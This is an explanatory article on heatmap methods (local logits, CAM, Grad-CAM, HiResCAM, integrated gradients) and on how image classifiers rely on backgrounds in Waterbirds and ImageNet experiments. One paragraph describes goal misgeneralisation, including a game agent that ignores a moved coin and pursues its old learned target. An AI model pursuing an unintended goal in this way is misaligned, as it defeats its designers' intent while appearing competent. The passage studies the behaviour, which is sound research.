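# Prediction heatmaps: which image regions drive a classifier's output when the data change

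## What a prediction heatmap is and what a change of background tests

A prediction heatmap is an image overlay that gives each region of a picture a number describing its part in the output of an image classifier, a program that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. Software usually shows high numbers in warm colours and low numbers in cool ones. Researchers draw these maps largely to find out whether a label depends on the object it names or on the scene around that object. This is hard to tell when new pictures resemble the training pictures, because objects tend to appear in the same kinds of place. Pictures of a familiar object in an unfamiliar place make it easier to separate the object's influence from the scene's.

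The *core region* is the pixels of the object named by the label, and the *background* is every other pixel. *Segment to Recognize Robustly* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2024) makes the same distinction but calls the core region "foreground", and some papers call the background "context". An *object mask* marks the core region in a given image and may be an exact outline or just a box.

### From pixels to a label

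Much of the work on heatmaps and backgrounds concerns convolutional neural networks. These networks apply small learned filters at every position of the image, then apply further filters to the results, through many layers. This produces a *feature grid*, a coarse grid of cells laid over the image. Each cell holds a list of numbers, each measuring how strongly a learned pattern appears around that cell. ResNet-50, a standard network in this literature, reduces a 224 by 224 pixel image to a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 numbers per cell. A cell responds most to the patch of image beneath it, but pixels well outside the patch also affect it because the filters overlap from layer to layer.

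Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, describe the network as a backbone that produces the grid, followed by a linear classifier that computes one raw score per class from it. To compute these scores, ResNet-50 averages the grid over all locations (global average pooling), then takes a weighted sum of the averaged features for each class.

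Each raw score is a *logit*. Logits can take any value, so the *softmax* function converts them into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. With two classes, logits of 5 and 2 become about 95% and 5%, and so do logits of 105 and 102, because only the gaps between logits affect the probabilities. This is one reason a map of a single logit and a map of a probability can differ for the same region.

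### Three questions about one region

A *map of local predictions* shows which class the classifier assigns to each region, and with what score. To make one, we apply the output layer to each cell of the feature grid separately, instead of to the average of the cells. An *attribution map* divides one score for the whole image among the regions, using gradients or passing relevance backwards through the network, so the number at each location is a contribution to the total. A *removal map* records how much the prediction changes when someone hides or deletes a region and runs the classifier again.

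These can differ greatly, so reading them all as pictures of "what mattered" can mislead. In a small invented example, a classifier has two classes, waterbird and landbird, and a feature grid of four cells. The image shows a landbird in one cell, water in two and sky in the fourth. Averaging the local scores over the four cells gives image-level logits of 5 for waterbird and 2 for landbird, so the classifier predicts "waterbird" with a probability of 95%. Removing a cell here means setting both of its scores to zero.

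| Cell | Local scores (waterbird, landbird) | Class at that location | Contribution to the waterbird logit | Waterbird probability without the cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 2, 6 | landbird | +0.5 | 98% |
| Water, left | 8, 0 | waterbird | +2 | 73% |
| Water, right | 8, 0 | waterbird | +2 | 73% |
| Sky | 2, 2 | tie | +0.5 | 95% |

In the bird's row, the classifier assigns the correct class, landbird, at that location. The same cell also contributes positively to the waterbird logit, because its waterbird score is above zero, though lower than its landbird score. Deleting the cell raises the waterbird probability, since the image loses most of its evidence for a landbird. Someone who saw only the attribution map for the waterbird logit might conclude that the bird helped produce the wrong label, when it was the main evidence against that label.

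Each of the two water cells supplies two fifths of the waterbird logit, but deleting only one doesn't change the label. Deleting both lowers the waterbird probability to 27% and changes the label. A removal map that hides one region at a time will therefore understate evidence that several regions share. In a real network, unlike in the table, hiding pixels also alters neighbouring grid cells, and whatever fills the gap has features of its own.

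Real photographs show the same kind of disagreement between a region and the whole. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) gives two examples from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. CLIP labelled a tight crop around an apple "apple" with 99% confidence, but labelled the full photograph "tennis ball" with 89%. It labelled a cropped car "plug" with 46% confidence, but got the full picture right with 80%. A crop only roughly approximates a local prediction, since the classifier receives a new image rather than one cell of a grid. Still, the examples show that a correct prediction for the object does not guarantee a correct one for the whole image, or vice versa. A claim that a classifier "relied on the background" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which of these predictions was measured.

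### Spurious correlations and unfamiliar images

A *spurious correlation* is a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes how Ribeiro and colleagues created one deliberately. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies and made sure every wolf picture had snow in it. The classifier then predicted "wolf" when a picture had snow and "husky" when it didn't, whatever the animal looked like.

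Pictures of wolves on summer grass would expose that classifier to a *distribution shift*, a systematic difference between the training images and the images it is later given. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) distinguishes shifts in how often each label occurs from shifts in how images with a given label look. A change of background is the second kind, because it changes how the wolf pictures look, even if wolves are as common as before.

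Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas object in both of their papers to the judgement implied by the word "spurious", because backgrounds often carry real information. The owners standing next to a dog may be the only clue to which dog it is, and a bear with half-hidden facial markings is easier to identify when its habitat is visible. They cite an experiment in which Taesiri and colleagues trained separate classifiers on objects and on backgrounds from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The background classifier correctly labelled nearly 75% of the images that the object classifier got wrong. The objection seems right that dependence on the background is not a fault in itself, but it can do harm if the correlation no longer holds where people use the classifier.

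In a dataset of fungi, Janouskova and colleagues found a photograph whose species a network could name with high confidence from the background alone, after the mushroom was masked out. This was probably because the frame included a hand and a training photograph had a very similar viewpoint. High accuracy on such pictures would not make the network safe to rely on when deciding whether a mushroom is edible.

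An *out-of-distribution image* comes from a different distribution than the training images. *Heatmap-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) separates images with a "non-semantic shift" from images of a different object category. A wolf on grass, for example, is a known object in a new setting, so a good classifier should still return the correct label. But if a classifier with only bird labels is given a picture of a boat, every label is wrong, and the best it can do is return a low score or a warning.

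Backgrounds can mislead a classifier in both situations. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, treat an image as the product of invariant features, such as the shape of a beak, and environmental features, such as water. They use this distinction to further divide images of objects that belong to no known class. An image of a boat on water has the environmental features of the waterbird class without the invariant ones, while an image of a cat indoors has neither. As they expected, the boat was the harder case, and their classifiers labelled 93.9% of water scenes without birds "waterbird".

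When a known object appears in a new setting, one can place an object mask over the heatmap and compare the core region with the background. If the object belongs to no known class, the image has no core region, because none of the available labels names anything in it. The heatmap can still show which part of the scene produced a high score, but there is no correct region to compare it with.

### The Waterbirds dataset

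Photographs from the wild rarely allow a clean test, because object and scene vary together. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) therefore built a dataset with controlled backgrounds for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They started from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, a collection of bird photographs with a species name and a pixel-level mask for each bird. They labeled seabirds (such as gulls and puffins) and waterfowl (such as mallards) as "waterbird", and all other species as "landbird". They then cut out each bird along its mask and pasted it onto a scene from Places, a collection of photographs of locations. They used ocean and natural lake scenes as water backgrounds, and bamboo and broadleaf forests as land backgrounds.

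In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land. Only 56 of its 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. In the validation and test sets, each type of bird appears equally often on either background, so that the combinations that are rare in training are numerous enough to measure. Ming and colleagues weakened the correlation by training on versions in which 50%, 70% or 90% of birds match their background. At 50%, the background carries no information about the type of bird. Setpal and Liu strengthened the correlation by using Waterbirds-100, in which every training bird matches its background.

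Accuracy on ordinary test images cannot reveal reliance on the background, because an ordinary test set comes from the same source as the training set and so has the same proportions of each combination of bird and background. A classifier that ignored the bird and labeled each image by its scene would be right 95% of the time on such a test set, but wrong about every bird in an unusual place. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in the usual way. Its accuracy, weighted by the training proportions, was 97.3%, only 2.3 points above what the scene alone would give. On the worst of the four combinations, its accuracy was 60.0%.

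A closer look at the training set would not have helped either, because the same network labelled every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. A network of that size can presumably fit these exceptions individually without learning anything general from them. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes theoretical work that offers a reason why the exceptions have so little effect. According to that work, training with the standard cross-entropy loss favours solutions that put the widest possible margin between the classes. A feature that agrees with the label most of the time can widen that margin, so the network uses it even though the bird alone would be enough to classify every image.

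Separate accuracies for each combination expose the problem only if someone has already guessed that the background matters and labelled it. They also describe groups of images, whereas a heatmap describes a single image and needs no background label. Waterbirds allows an independent check on heatmaps because every bird has a mask and researchers can change the background at will. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) replaces each background with one from the opposite category and leaves the bird's pixels unchanged, so any change in the output must come from the new background. This is in effect a removal test on the whole background. It has an advantage over blacking out or blurring the background, which produces artificial images unlike those the classifier was trained on.

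*Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (2021) points out that some of the dataset's "water" scenes contain a very small body of water that mostly reflects the surrounding trees. To avoid such scenes, the paper selects 200 clear land scenes and 300 clear water scenes and generates thousands of backgrounds from them by rotating, zooming and changing the brightness. With the original scenes, swapping "land" for "water" sometimes swaps one set of trees for another, so an unchanged output does not show that the classifier ignores the background.

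Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, are interested in such classifiers as small, measurable cases of *goal misgeneralisation*. Shah and colleagues define this as competent pursuit of an unintended goal in a new setting despite correct feedback in training. A network that labels scenes instead of birds fits the definition because it still tells water from land well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent was trained to collect a coin in a video game. After researchers moved the coin, the agent still moved through the game well, but it ignored the coin and went to the old location. In both cases, two rules fitted the training data about equally well, and only a change of surroundings showed which one the system had learned.

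## Applying the classifier's output layer at each location

If a classifier misclassifies a Waterbirds image, a map of local predictions can show whether it still recognises the bird at the bird's location. Researchers first made such maps by running a classifier on small patches cut from the image. Applying the output layer of a whole-image classifier to each cell of the feature grid takes almost no extra computation, but the resulting map is harder to interpret.

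### Classifiers for small patches

Scans of tissue slides are tens of thousands of pixels wide, too large for a network to process at once, so pathology researchers divide them into tiles. In *Deep learning models for gastric signet ring cell carcinoma classification*, Kanavati, Ichihara and colleagues (2020) trained a network to detect a rare stomach cancer in tiles of 224 by 224 pixels. They moved this window across each slide in steps of 112 pixels and coloured one block of the heatmap by each tile's cancer probability. They gave each slide the highest probability of any of its tiles, which suits a disease that can be diagnosed from one small area. Each number on such a map depends only on the pixels of its tile. Smaller steps give a finer map, but the network has to run more often.

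Radhakrishnan, Uhler and colleagues (2017), in *PatchNet*, used patches only 21 pixels wide and averaged their probabilities. They argued that a classifier given the whole image can rely on a single telltale feature, whereas one that classifies each patch separately has to learn all the features that help. On photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions, PatchNet's test accuracy was 75.3%, against 74.2% for VGG-11, a standard network. Its heatmaps also matched the features that pathologists had marked better than maps from Grad-CAM, a gradient method, did (0.788 against 0.725, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). On two benign images, the Grad-CAM maps marked coloured bandages as signs of malignancy. However, small patches remove context that the classifier may need.

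In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) applied the idea to a task with 1,000 classes. Their BagNet is a ResNet-50 in which they replaced many 3 by 3 filters with 1 by 1 filters, so that each cell of the final grid depends on a patch at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. A linear layer converts each patch's features into logits, and the network averages these over the image. With 33-pixel patches, the correct label was among the five highest-scoring labels for 87.6% of images. A BagNet has no information about how the parts of an object fit together, so five loose wheels would give it more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle.

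Since each patch has its own logits, Brendel and Bethge could search the validation images for the patches with the most evidence for a class. For the tench, a large fish, many of these patches showed fingers against a greenish background, because people tend to hold the fish up like a trophy. The fingers are outside the core region, so their correlation with the class is spurious. In a photograph of a deer, however, the BagNets largely ignored the forest.

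It is less clear how far these findings extend to ordinary networks. When Brendel and Bethge masked the patches that a BagNet's heatmap ranked highest, the class probability also fell in VGG-16, ResNet-50 and two other networks. It fell further than when they masked patches chosen by several attribution methods computed on those networks. The networks therefore seem to use many of the same image parts as the BagNet, though not necessarily in the same way.

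### Why the local logits average to the image's logits

An ordinary classifier allows the same decomposition, without retraining, if it ends in global average pooling and a single linear layer. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, sets out the argument. Let the grid have N cells, with a list of features hᵢ at cell i. The linear layer has a table of weights W and a constant b for each class. The classifier first averages the features and then computes the image's logits z:

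z = W · (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_N)/N + b

We can instead apply the layer to each cell separately, which gives local logits zᵢ = W · hᵢ + b. Their average is

(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_N)/N = W · (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_N)/N + b = z

The two results agree because multiplying a sum by W is the same as multiplying each term by W and then adding, and because averaging N copies of b gives b. The image's logit for each class is therefore exactly the mean of that class's local logits.

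*Class activation mapping* (CAM), an older technique, uses the same fact. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) multiplied each feature in a cell by its weight for a chosen class and added up the products. They summed over the cells instead of averaging, and set the constant b to zero because it had little effect on accuracy. Apart from that constant and the factor N, a class activation map is the grid of local logits for one class. This makes it an attribution map, whereas a map of local predictions compares all classes at each cell. For a photograph of a domed building, the "dome" map highlighted the rounded top and the "palace" map the flat part below.

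Software usually hides part of this information. In *CAPE*, Chowdhury, Liao and colleagues describe the common procedure, which sets negative values to zero and stretches the rest across the full colour range, separately for each class. The reader then can't see evidence against a class or compare the maps of two classes. A husky photograph gave similar maps for "Siberian husky" and "Alaskan malamute", so they did little to explain why the classifier chose one over the other.

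The averaging result also requires the output layer to be linear. Karjauv trained a small ResNet twice, once with a linear output layer and once with a three-layer one. Accuracy hardly changed (70.5% and 71.4%), but the share of cells on the object whose local label was correct fell from 52.8% to 16.3%. This may be because the three-layer version relies on combinations of features that no single cell contains. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, covered in the next section, extend class activation mapping to other output layers.

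### A waterbird on land and on water

With two classes, the difference between their logits determines the label, and the difference for the whole image is likewise the average of the differences at each cell. In the invented example below, each number is a cell's waterbird logit minus its landbird logit, so a positive number favours "waterbird". Both images contain the same waterbird.

| Background | Bird cell | Three background cells | Mean | Label for the image |
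|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | +4 | −2, −2, −1 | −0.25 | landbird |
| Water | +4 | +2, +2, +1 | +2.25 | waterbird |

In the land image, the classifier outputs "landbird" even though it assigns "waterbird" at the bird's location. The bird adds +1 to the mean in both images, while the background adds −1.25 on land and +1.25 on water. The water background alone would have produced the label "waterbird", so the correct label in the second image is no evidence that the output depended on the bird.

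The example keeps the bird's score at +4 in both places, but in a real network the new background would change that score too.

Averaging also makes the label depend on the size of the object. If the bird filled two of the four cells, with scores of +4, +4, −2 and −1, the mean on land would be +1.25 and the label would be correct. On the 7 by 7 grid of a ResNet-50, a bird confined to one cell with a score of +4 is mislabeled if the other 48 cells average less than about −0.08. Taking the maximum instead of the mean would label the small bird correctly, but then one high-scoring patch of water could cause a landbird to be labeled a waterbird. Karjauv therefore recommends choosing the pooling rule with a particular kind of failure in mind.

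An *adversarial attack*, a set of small pixel changes designed to produce a chosen wrong label, can also exploit the average. Karjauv ran one with "sombrero" as the target. The pixel changes switched the predictions of individual cells to "sombrero" until those cells outweighed the correct ones.

Averaging the cells' probabilities does not give the same result as averaging their scores. In the table's first row, the mean score of −0.25 corresponds to a waterbird probability of 44%, but converting each cell's score to a probability and then averaging gives 37%. The two procedures can also predict different labels. If all three land cells scored −1, the mean score would be +0.25, which predicts "waterbird", but the mean waterbird probability would be 45%, which predicts "landbird". Chowdhury and colleagues retrain the final layer so that the regional probabilities add up to the prediction.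 Their map is then exact for the retrained classifier, which may sometimes disagree with the original.

### Karjauv's tests on ImageNet photographs

Karjauv tested how often local predictions are correct in five classifiers that others had trained on ImageNet. EfficientNet-B0, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B are convolutional networks. Swin-B is a *transformer*, a network that cuts the image into patches and passes information between them, and MaxViT-B combines the two designs. All five use global average pooling over a 7 by 7 grid.

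ImageNet supplies boxes around the labelled objects, which served as object masks. Karjauv counted a cell as an object cell if any part of it overlapped a box, and as a background cell otherwise. Each classifier processed three versions of every photograph: the original, one with everything outside the boxes hidden, and one with everything inside them hidden. All figures in the table are percentages, and "correct" means the ImageNet label scored highest.

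| Classifier | Image label correct | At least one object cell correct | Share of object cells correct | At least one background cell with the object's label | The same with the object hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 78.4 | 93.7 | 44.0 | 55.3 | 24.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.3 | 94.3 | 33.7 | 34.5 | 28.7 |
| ConvNeXt | 83.7 | 94.7 | 58.3 | 55.2 | 34.7 |
| Swin | 83.1 | 94.2 | 75.2 | 89.2 | 35.8 |
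| MaxViT | 84.7 | 94.8 | 77.3 | 90.3 | 37.9 |

In about 94% of photographs, at least one object cell had the correct label, including many where the image-level label was wrong. Hiding the background barely changed the share of correct object cells, which went from 33.7% to 33.5% in ResNet-50 and from 75.2% to 76.0% in Swin. The local predictions on the object therefore did not depend much on its surroundings.

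ResNet-50 labelled 80.3% of images correctly, although only a third of its object cells had the correct label. This can happen because the classifier averages the cells' scores rather than their labels, so a class that comes second in most cells can have the highest mean if a different class comes first in each. The boxes also include corners that the object does not fill, so some "object" cells contain only background.

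Many ImageNet photographs contain several things that could justify a label, so Karjauv also used ReaL, a set of labels for which people recorded every suitable class. The classes found somewhere on the grid covered 89.7% to 92.0% of these labels. The image-level prediction matched one of them in 84.7% to 88.5% of photographs. This comparison favours the grid because it can yield up to 49 labels per photograph, while the image-level prediction is a single label.

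A separate experiment shows that local recognition can develop from image-level labels alone. Karjauv generated pictures with three to five geometric symbols and labeled each picture with one of its visible symbols, chosen at random. No classifier could know which symbol had been chosen, so the best possible accuracy was about 26%. A ResNet-18 and a small transformer both came close to that limit. The ResNet-18 assigned a correct symbol in 94% of the cells that contained one, while the transformer did so in 63%, which fell to 35.5% with longer training. Karjauv does not treat this gap as evidence that one design is better than the other.

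### When the background alone produces the label

For some classes, background cells kept the object's label after Karjauv hid the object. With the ball hidden, at least one background cell was still labeled "basketball" in 98% of MaxViT's basketball images and 96% of Swin's. These labels often fell on players and the court. The same happened with "bearskin", the tall fur hat some soldiers wear, probably because of the uniforms.

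Hiding the object sometimes made its label *more* common in the background. In ResNet-50, the share of images with the label in at least one background cell rose from 33.3% to 71.8% for the jacamar, a forest bird, and from 32.7% to 55.1% for the tench. These increases do not necessarily mean that foliage or fingers had replaced the hidden animal as evidence.

Karjauv examined one such case, a photograph of a garden spider in its web. ResNet-50 assigned "garden spider" to the spider's cells and "spider web" to cells on the web. When Karjauv covered the spider with a plain mask, several web cells switched to "garden spider", while the label for the whole image stayed "garden spider". Karjauv then had an image generator remove the spider and fill in the gap, and the web cells kept the label "spider web". Adding the same mask to the generated picture made some of them switch again, as did adding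 masks of other colours.

In this photograph, the mask was enough to cause the change, but neither the web nor the absence of the spider was. It is unclear why, and one image can't show how common the effect is. But until someone repeats the tests without a mask, the rises for the jacamar and the tench are weak evidence that the classifier relies on the background. The same doubt applies to some extent to the right-hand column of the table.

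### How many cells would be correct by chance

The gap between local and image-level results was wider on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. ResNet-50 labelled 7.2% of them correctly, but at least one of its 49 cells had the correct label in 38.9%. The figures were 3.8% and 30.6% for EfficientNet, the weakest of the five, and 23.3% and 56.9% for MaxViT, the strongest. Karjauv takes this as a sign that many failures arise when the classifier averages the cells, after it has recognised the object in at least one of them.

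One correct cell is a weak test, however, and Karjauv gives no chance baseline. *ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) provides one for a similar measurement. They gave classifiers many enlarged or reduced crops of each image and counted the image as correct if the classifier labelled any crop correctly. Their baseline is the number of attempts divided by the number of classes. With 36 crops, it is 3.6% for 1,000 classes and 18% for the 200 classes of ImageNet-A. With 324 crops and 200 classes, it reaches 100%, so ResNet-50's apparently good 66.7% on ImageNet-A was below the baseline.

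By the same calculation, the chance baseline for 49 cells is 4.9% if the classifier chooses among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and 24.5% if it chooses only among the 200 in ImageNet-A. ResNet-50's 38.9% is above both baselines, but EfficientNet's 30.6% is only slightly above the 24.5% baseline. About 94% of ordinary ImageNet photographs had a correct object cell, which is too high for chance to be a plausible explanation.

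Random guessing is also an easy baseline to beat, because a classifier's wrong guesses tend to be plausible. Giving ResNet-50 five guesses for the whole image raises its accuracy on ImageNet-A from 7.2% to 24.8% without any grid. A better control would count how often at least one cell is labeled with a plausible class that is not in the picture. *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2023) partly addresses this problem. The transformers had at least one correct location in more images than they classified correctly, and in significantly more images than a network with random weights did.

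The choice of pictures also widens the gap. ImageNet-A includes only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, which lowers image-level accuracy by design but need not lower the local results as much.

A test that allows only one attempt gives better support for Karjauv's reading. Taesiri and colleagues enlarged each ImageNet-A picture and kept the centre, which raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. The surroundings or the small size of the objects must therefore account for some of the failures, but most remained. Nobody can turn the 38.9% directly into a better classifier, because choosing the correct cell requires knowing the answer.

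Chance matches are even more likely when there are fewer classes. Karjauv also attached linear output layers to networks that had learned without ImageNet's labels and tested them on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 classes. DINOv2 did best, with at least one object cell labeled correctly in 93.5% of cases. With the object hidden, at least one background cell still had its label in 53% to 84% of cases, depending on the network. But most of the transformers in this test had 196 cells, more than twice the number of classes, so these rates are weak evidence that the classifier relied on the scene.

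### Cells without a correct label

An ImageNet classifier has to give every cell one of its 1,000 labels, none of which means "nothing in particular". On a patch of blank wall, the highest-scoring class may be almost arbitrary, because training only required a good average over the image, not a correct label for each cell.

One remedy is to leave out cells whose scores fall below a threshold. Karjauv tried several scores, but filtering by any of them removed correct labels along with the unwanted ones. In ConvNeXt, one threshold reduced the share of images with the object's label in the background from 55.2% to 45.4%, but also reduced the share of correct object cells from 58.3% to 54.1%. In Swin, one threshold lowered the share of correct object cells by 4.5 points and the background share by only 3.5. Many of the background labels evidently had high scores. Karjauv suggests giving classifiers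 a separate component for background during training, but has not built one.

### A cell is not the patch of pixels beneath it

So far, "the bird cell" has meant the cell that lies over the bird, but its features can come from elsewhere in the image. The *receptive field* of a cell is the set of pixels that can affect it. *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues, 2020) gives its maximum width in the last layer of ResNet-50 as 426 pixels, on images only 224 pixels wide. A cell near the centre can therefore draw on the entire picture, though nearby pixels usually have the most influence. Brendel and Bethge objected that the numbers in a class activation map divide up the score exactly, but nobody knows which pixels each number came from. In a 33-pixel BagNet, each number comes from a known patch 33 pixels wide.

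An exact decomposition does not solve this problem. Mackowiak and colleagues built a network whose steps are all reversible and used it to split the logarithm of a class's probability exactly among locations. In one picture of a bird, the head supported "limpkin", while the feathers looked more like those of an eagle or vulture. But their network's receptive field is even wider, at 538 pixels.

Information travels further still in transformers. Each patch has a *token*, a list of features that serves as a cell, and a mechanism called *attention* repeatedly mixes features from other tokens into it. In Karjauv's results, at least one background cell had the object's label in 89.2% of images with Swin and 90.3% with MaxViT, but in only 35.8% and 37.9% once the object was hidden. Much of what looked like evidence from the background had come from the object, so a map that labels the water "waterbird"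 doesn't by itself show that the classifier used the water.

Karjauv contrasts this with convolutional networks, where the label was less common in the background and its share fell by fewer points. ResNet-50 fits that description well, but EfficientNet fits it less well because its drop from 55.3% to 24.6% is proportionally nearly as large as those of Swin and MaxViT.

Vilas and colleagues studied the same exchange of information without covering any part of the image. In their transformer, the correct class ranked first at 60.73% of tokens. When they switched off attention between the image tokens, this fell to 0.12%, but the drop is less informative than it looks because the network had never learned to work without attention. In a second test, they deleted the object's tokens from the input instead of masking them. The share of background tokens where the correct class ranked first fell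 from 56.24% to 38.68%, so part of the evidence at those tokens had come from the object, but the scene was informative too. Deleting the background tokens reduced the share for object tokens from 71.91% to 44.70%, so these also relied on information from the scene.

According to *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022), the last layer of a vision transformer mixes the tokens until they all hold roughly the same information. Classifying from a single patch token instead of the whole image gave the correct label for 75.75% of validation images on average. A heatmap made from these tokens would tend to show the image-level label everywhere.

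How a transformer pools its tokens may also matter. Many transformers classify from one extra "class token" instead of an average, so the averaging result does not hold for them. Yet *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) reports that patch tokens stay more closely tied to their own locations in such a network than in one trained with global average pooling. If so, global average pooling makes the locations less trustworthy, even though it makes the averaging result exact. The one class-token transformer that Karjauv tested on ImageNet does not clearly support this. Its background cells had the object's label in 86.2% of images, nearly as often as Swin's, and in 24.4% once the object was hidden.

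## Attributing one prediction to regions with gradients and relevance

A grid of local logits divides a class's score exactly, but only in networks that end in global average pooling and one linear layer. Researchers mostly use gradients to divide the score in other networks or to trace it back to individual pixels. The *gradient* of a logit with respect to a number inside the network is the rate at which the logit changes when that number changes slightly. If raising a feature by 0.01 raises the waterbird logit by 0.03, the gradient is 3. One backward pass through the network yields the gradients for every feature, so maps based on gradients can take little compute.

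### Grad-CAM and HiResCAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed a method that works on almost any convolutional network. It takes an image and a class of the user's choice, and has five steps:

1. Run the classifier and keep the feature grid, usually from the last convolutional layer.
2. Compute the gradient of the class's logit with respect to every feature in every cell.
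3. Average each feature's gradients over all cells, which gives one weight per feature.
4. In each cell, multiply the features by their weights and add up the products.
5. Set negative sums to zero and enlarge the grid to the size of the image.

The averaging in the third step discards information about location. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, leave it out and multiply each feature by its own gradient in the same cell. Let hᵢ be the list of features in cell i, gᵢ the list of their gradients, and ḡ the average of those lists over all cells. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products:

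Grad-CAM at cell i, before clipping = ḡ · hᵢ

HiResCAM at cell i = gᵢ · hᵢ

Grad-CAM and HiResCAM differ when a feature raises a class's score in one place and lowers it in another. In a hypothetical network without pooling, a feature for smooth blue areas has the value 4 in the top cell (sky) and 2 in the bottom cell (water). The linear layer gives it a weight of −1 at the top and +3 at the bottom, so the waterbird logit is −4 + 6 = 2. HiResCAM yields −4 for the sky and +6 for the water. Grad-CAM averages the weights to +1 and yields 4 for the sky and 2 for the water. It therefore gives the highest value to the sky, which lowered the score, and its values sum to 6 instead of 2.

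With global average pooling, this difference disappears. Every cell counts equally in the average, so a feature's gradient in each cell is its weight in the linear layer divided by the number of cells. Because these gradients are identical, averaging them doesn't change them. Draelos and Carin prove that Grad-CAM before clipping, HiResCAM and class activation mapping then give the same map, apart from a constant factor. For Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, each map's values sum to the logit minus the layer's constant b.

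Setpal and Liu write that Grad-CAM, unlike HiResCAM, does not sum to the logits. This is true of networks in general, but not of the standard ResNet-50 they use, because it ends in pooling and one linear layer.

If a single linear layer takes the whole grid as input without pooling, the HiResCAM map still sums to the logit minus the constant, but the Grad-CAM map generally doesn't. If several layers follow the grid, as in VGG-16, neither map is guaranteed to sum to that value.

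Draelos and Carin compared the two methods on everyday photographs, using a ResNet and a DenseNet modified to end in one linear layer without pooling. Grad-CAM differed from the actual contributions for all 20 classes, while HiResCAM had zero error because its values are those contributions. Draelos and Carin also showed crowd workers pairs of maps for 250 combinations of image and class. In 18 of the 20 classes, workers more often picked the Grad-CAM map as the one focused on the object (61% against 26% for birds). In these networks, Grad-CAM therefore tended to make the classifier look more dependent on the object than it was.

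### Background evidence lost by clipping

Selvaraju and colleagues set negative values to zero because they wanted to find the regions that support a class. Regions with negative values probably belong to other categories, and keeping them made the maps less accurate at locating objects. But in a study of backgrounds, these regions may be the most important part of the map.

For the waterbird on land from the previous section, suppose the classifier has a single output, positive for "waterbird" and negative for "landbird", and the map assigns +4 to the bird and −2, −2 and −1 to the three background cells. These values sum to −1, so the classifier predicts "landbird". After clipping, the map has 4 on the bird and zeros elsewhere. It looks like the map of a classifier that uses only the bird, although the background caused the error.

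Clipping can also set a whole map to zero. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) reports that some Grad-CAM maps were entirely zero and excludes those cases as uninformative. Such a map can still be informative, because it can mean that every cell counted against the class.

One remedy is to make a second map from the negated gradients. In the example, this map would contain 2, 2 and 1 on the background and zero on the bird. Selvaraju and colleagues call such a map a counterfactual explanation, because removing the regions it highlights should make the classifier more confident in the chosen class. *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks* (2022) also describes Contrast-CAM, an extension of Grad-CAM for questions that contrast one class with another. A simpler remedy is to keep the signs and show positive and negative values in different colours.

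### Integrated gradients

A gradient describes only the effect of a small change in a feature, so it can be zero even when the feature matters a great deal. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although lowering the input to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

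Their method, integrated gradients, compares the image with a *baseline*, an image that stands for the absence of any content and is usually black. It fades the baseline into the image in small steps and computes the gradient for every pixel value at each step. If x is the image, x′ the baseline and F the classifier's output for a class, then

attribution of pixel value j = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × average gradient of F for pixel value j along the path

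For the function above, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and zero on the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the difference of 2 gives an attribution of 1.

The attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′), the change in output between baseline and image. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) calls this property *completeness* and notes that it makes the size and sign of an attribution meaningful. In practice the average is approximate and needs 20 to 300 steps to bring the sum within 5% of the correct total. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking the sum and adding steps if it is inaccurate.

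The choice of baseline affects the map. The factor (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) is zero wherever the image matches the baseline, so with a black baseline, a bird's black feathers get no attribution, however much the classifier depends on them. A baseline of random noise, which like a black image contains no objects, would give a different map.

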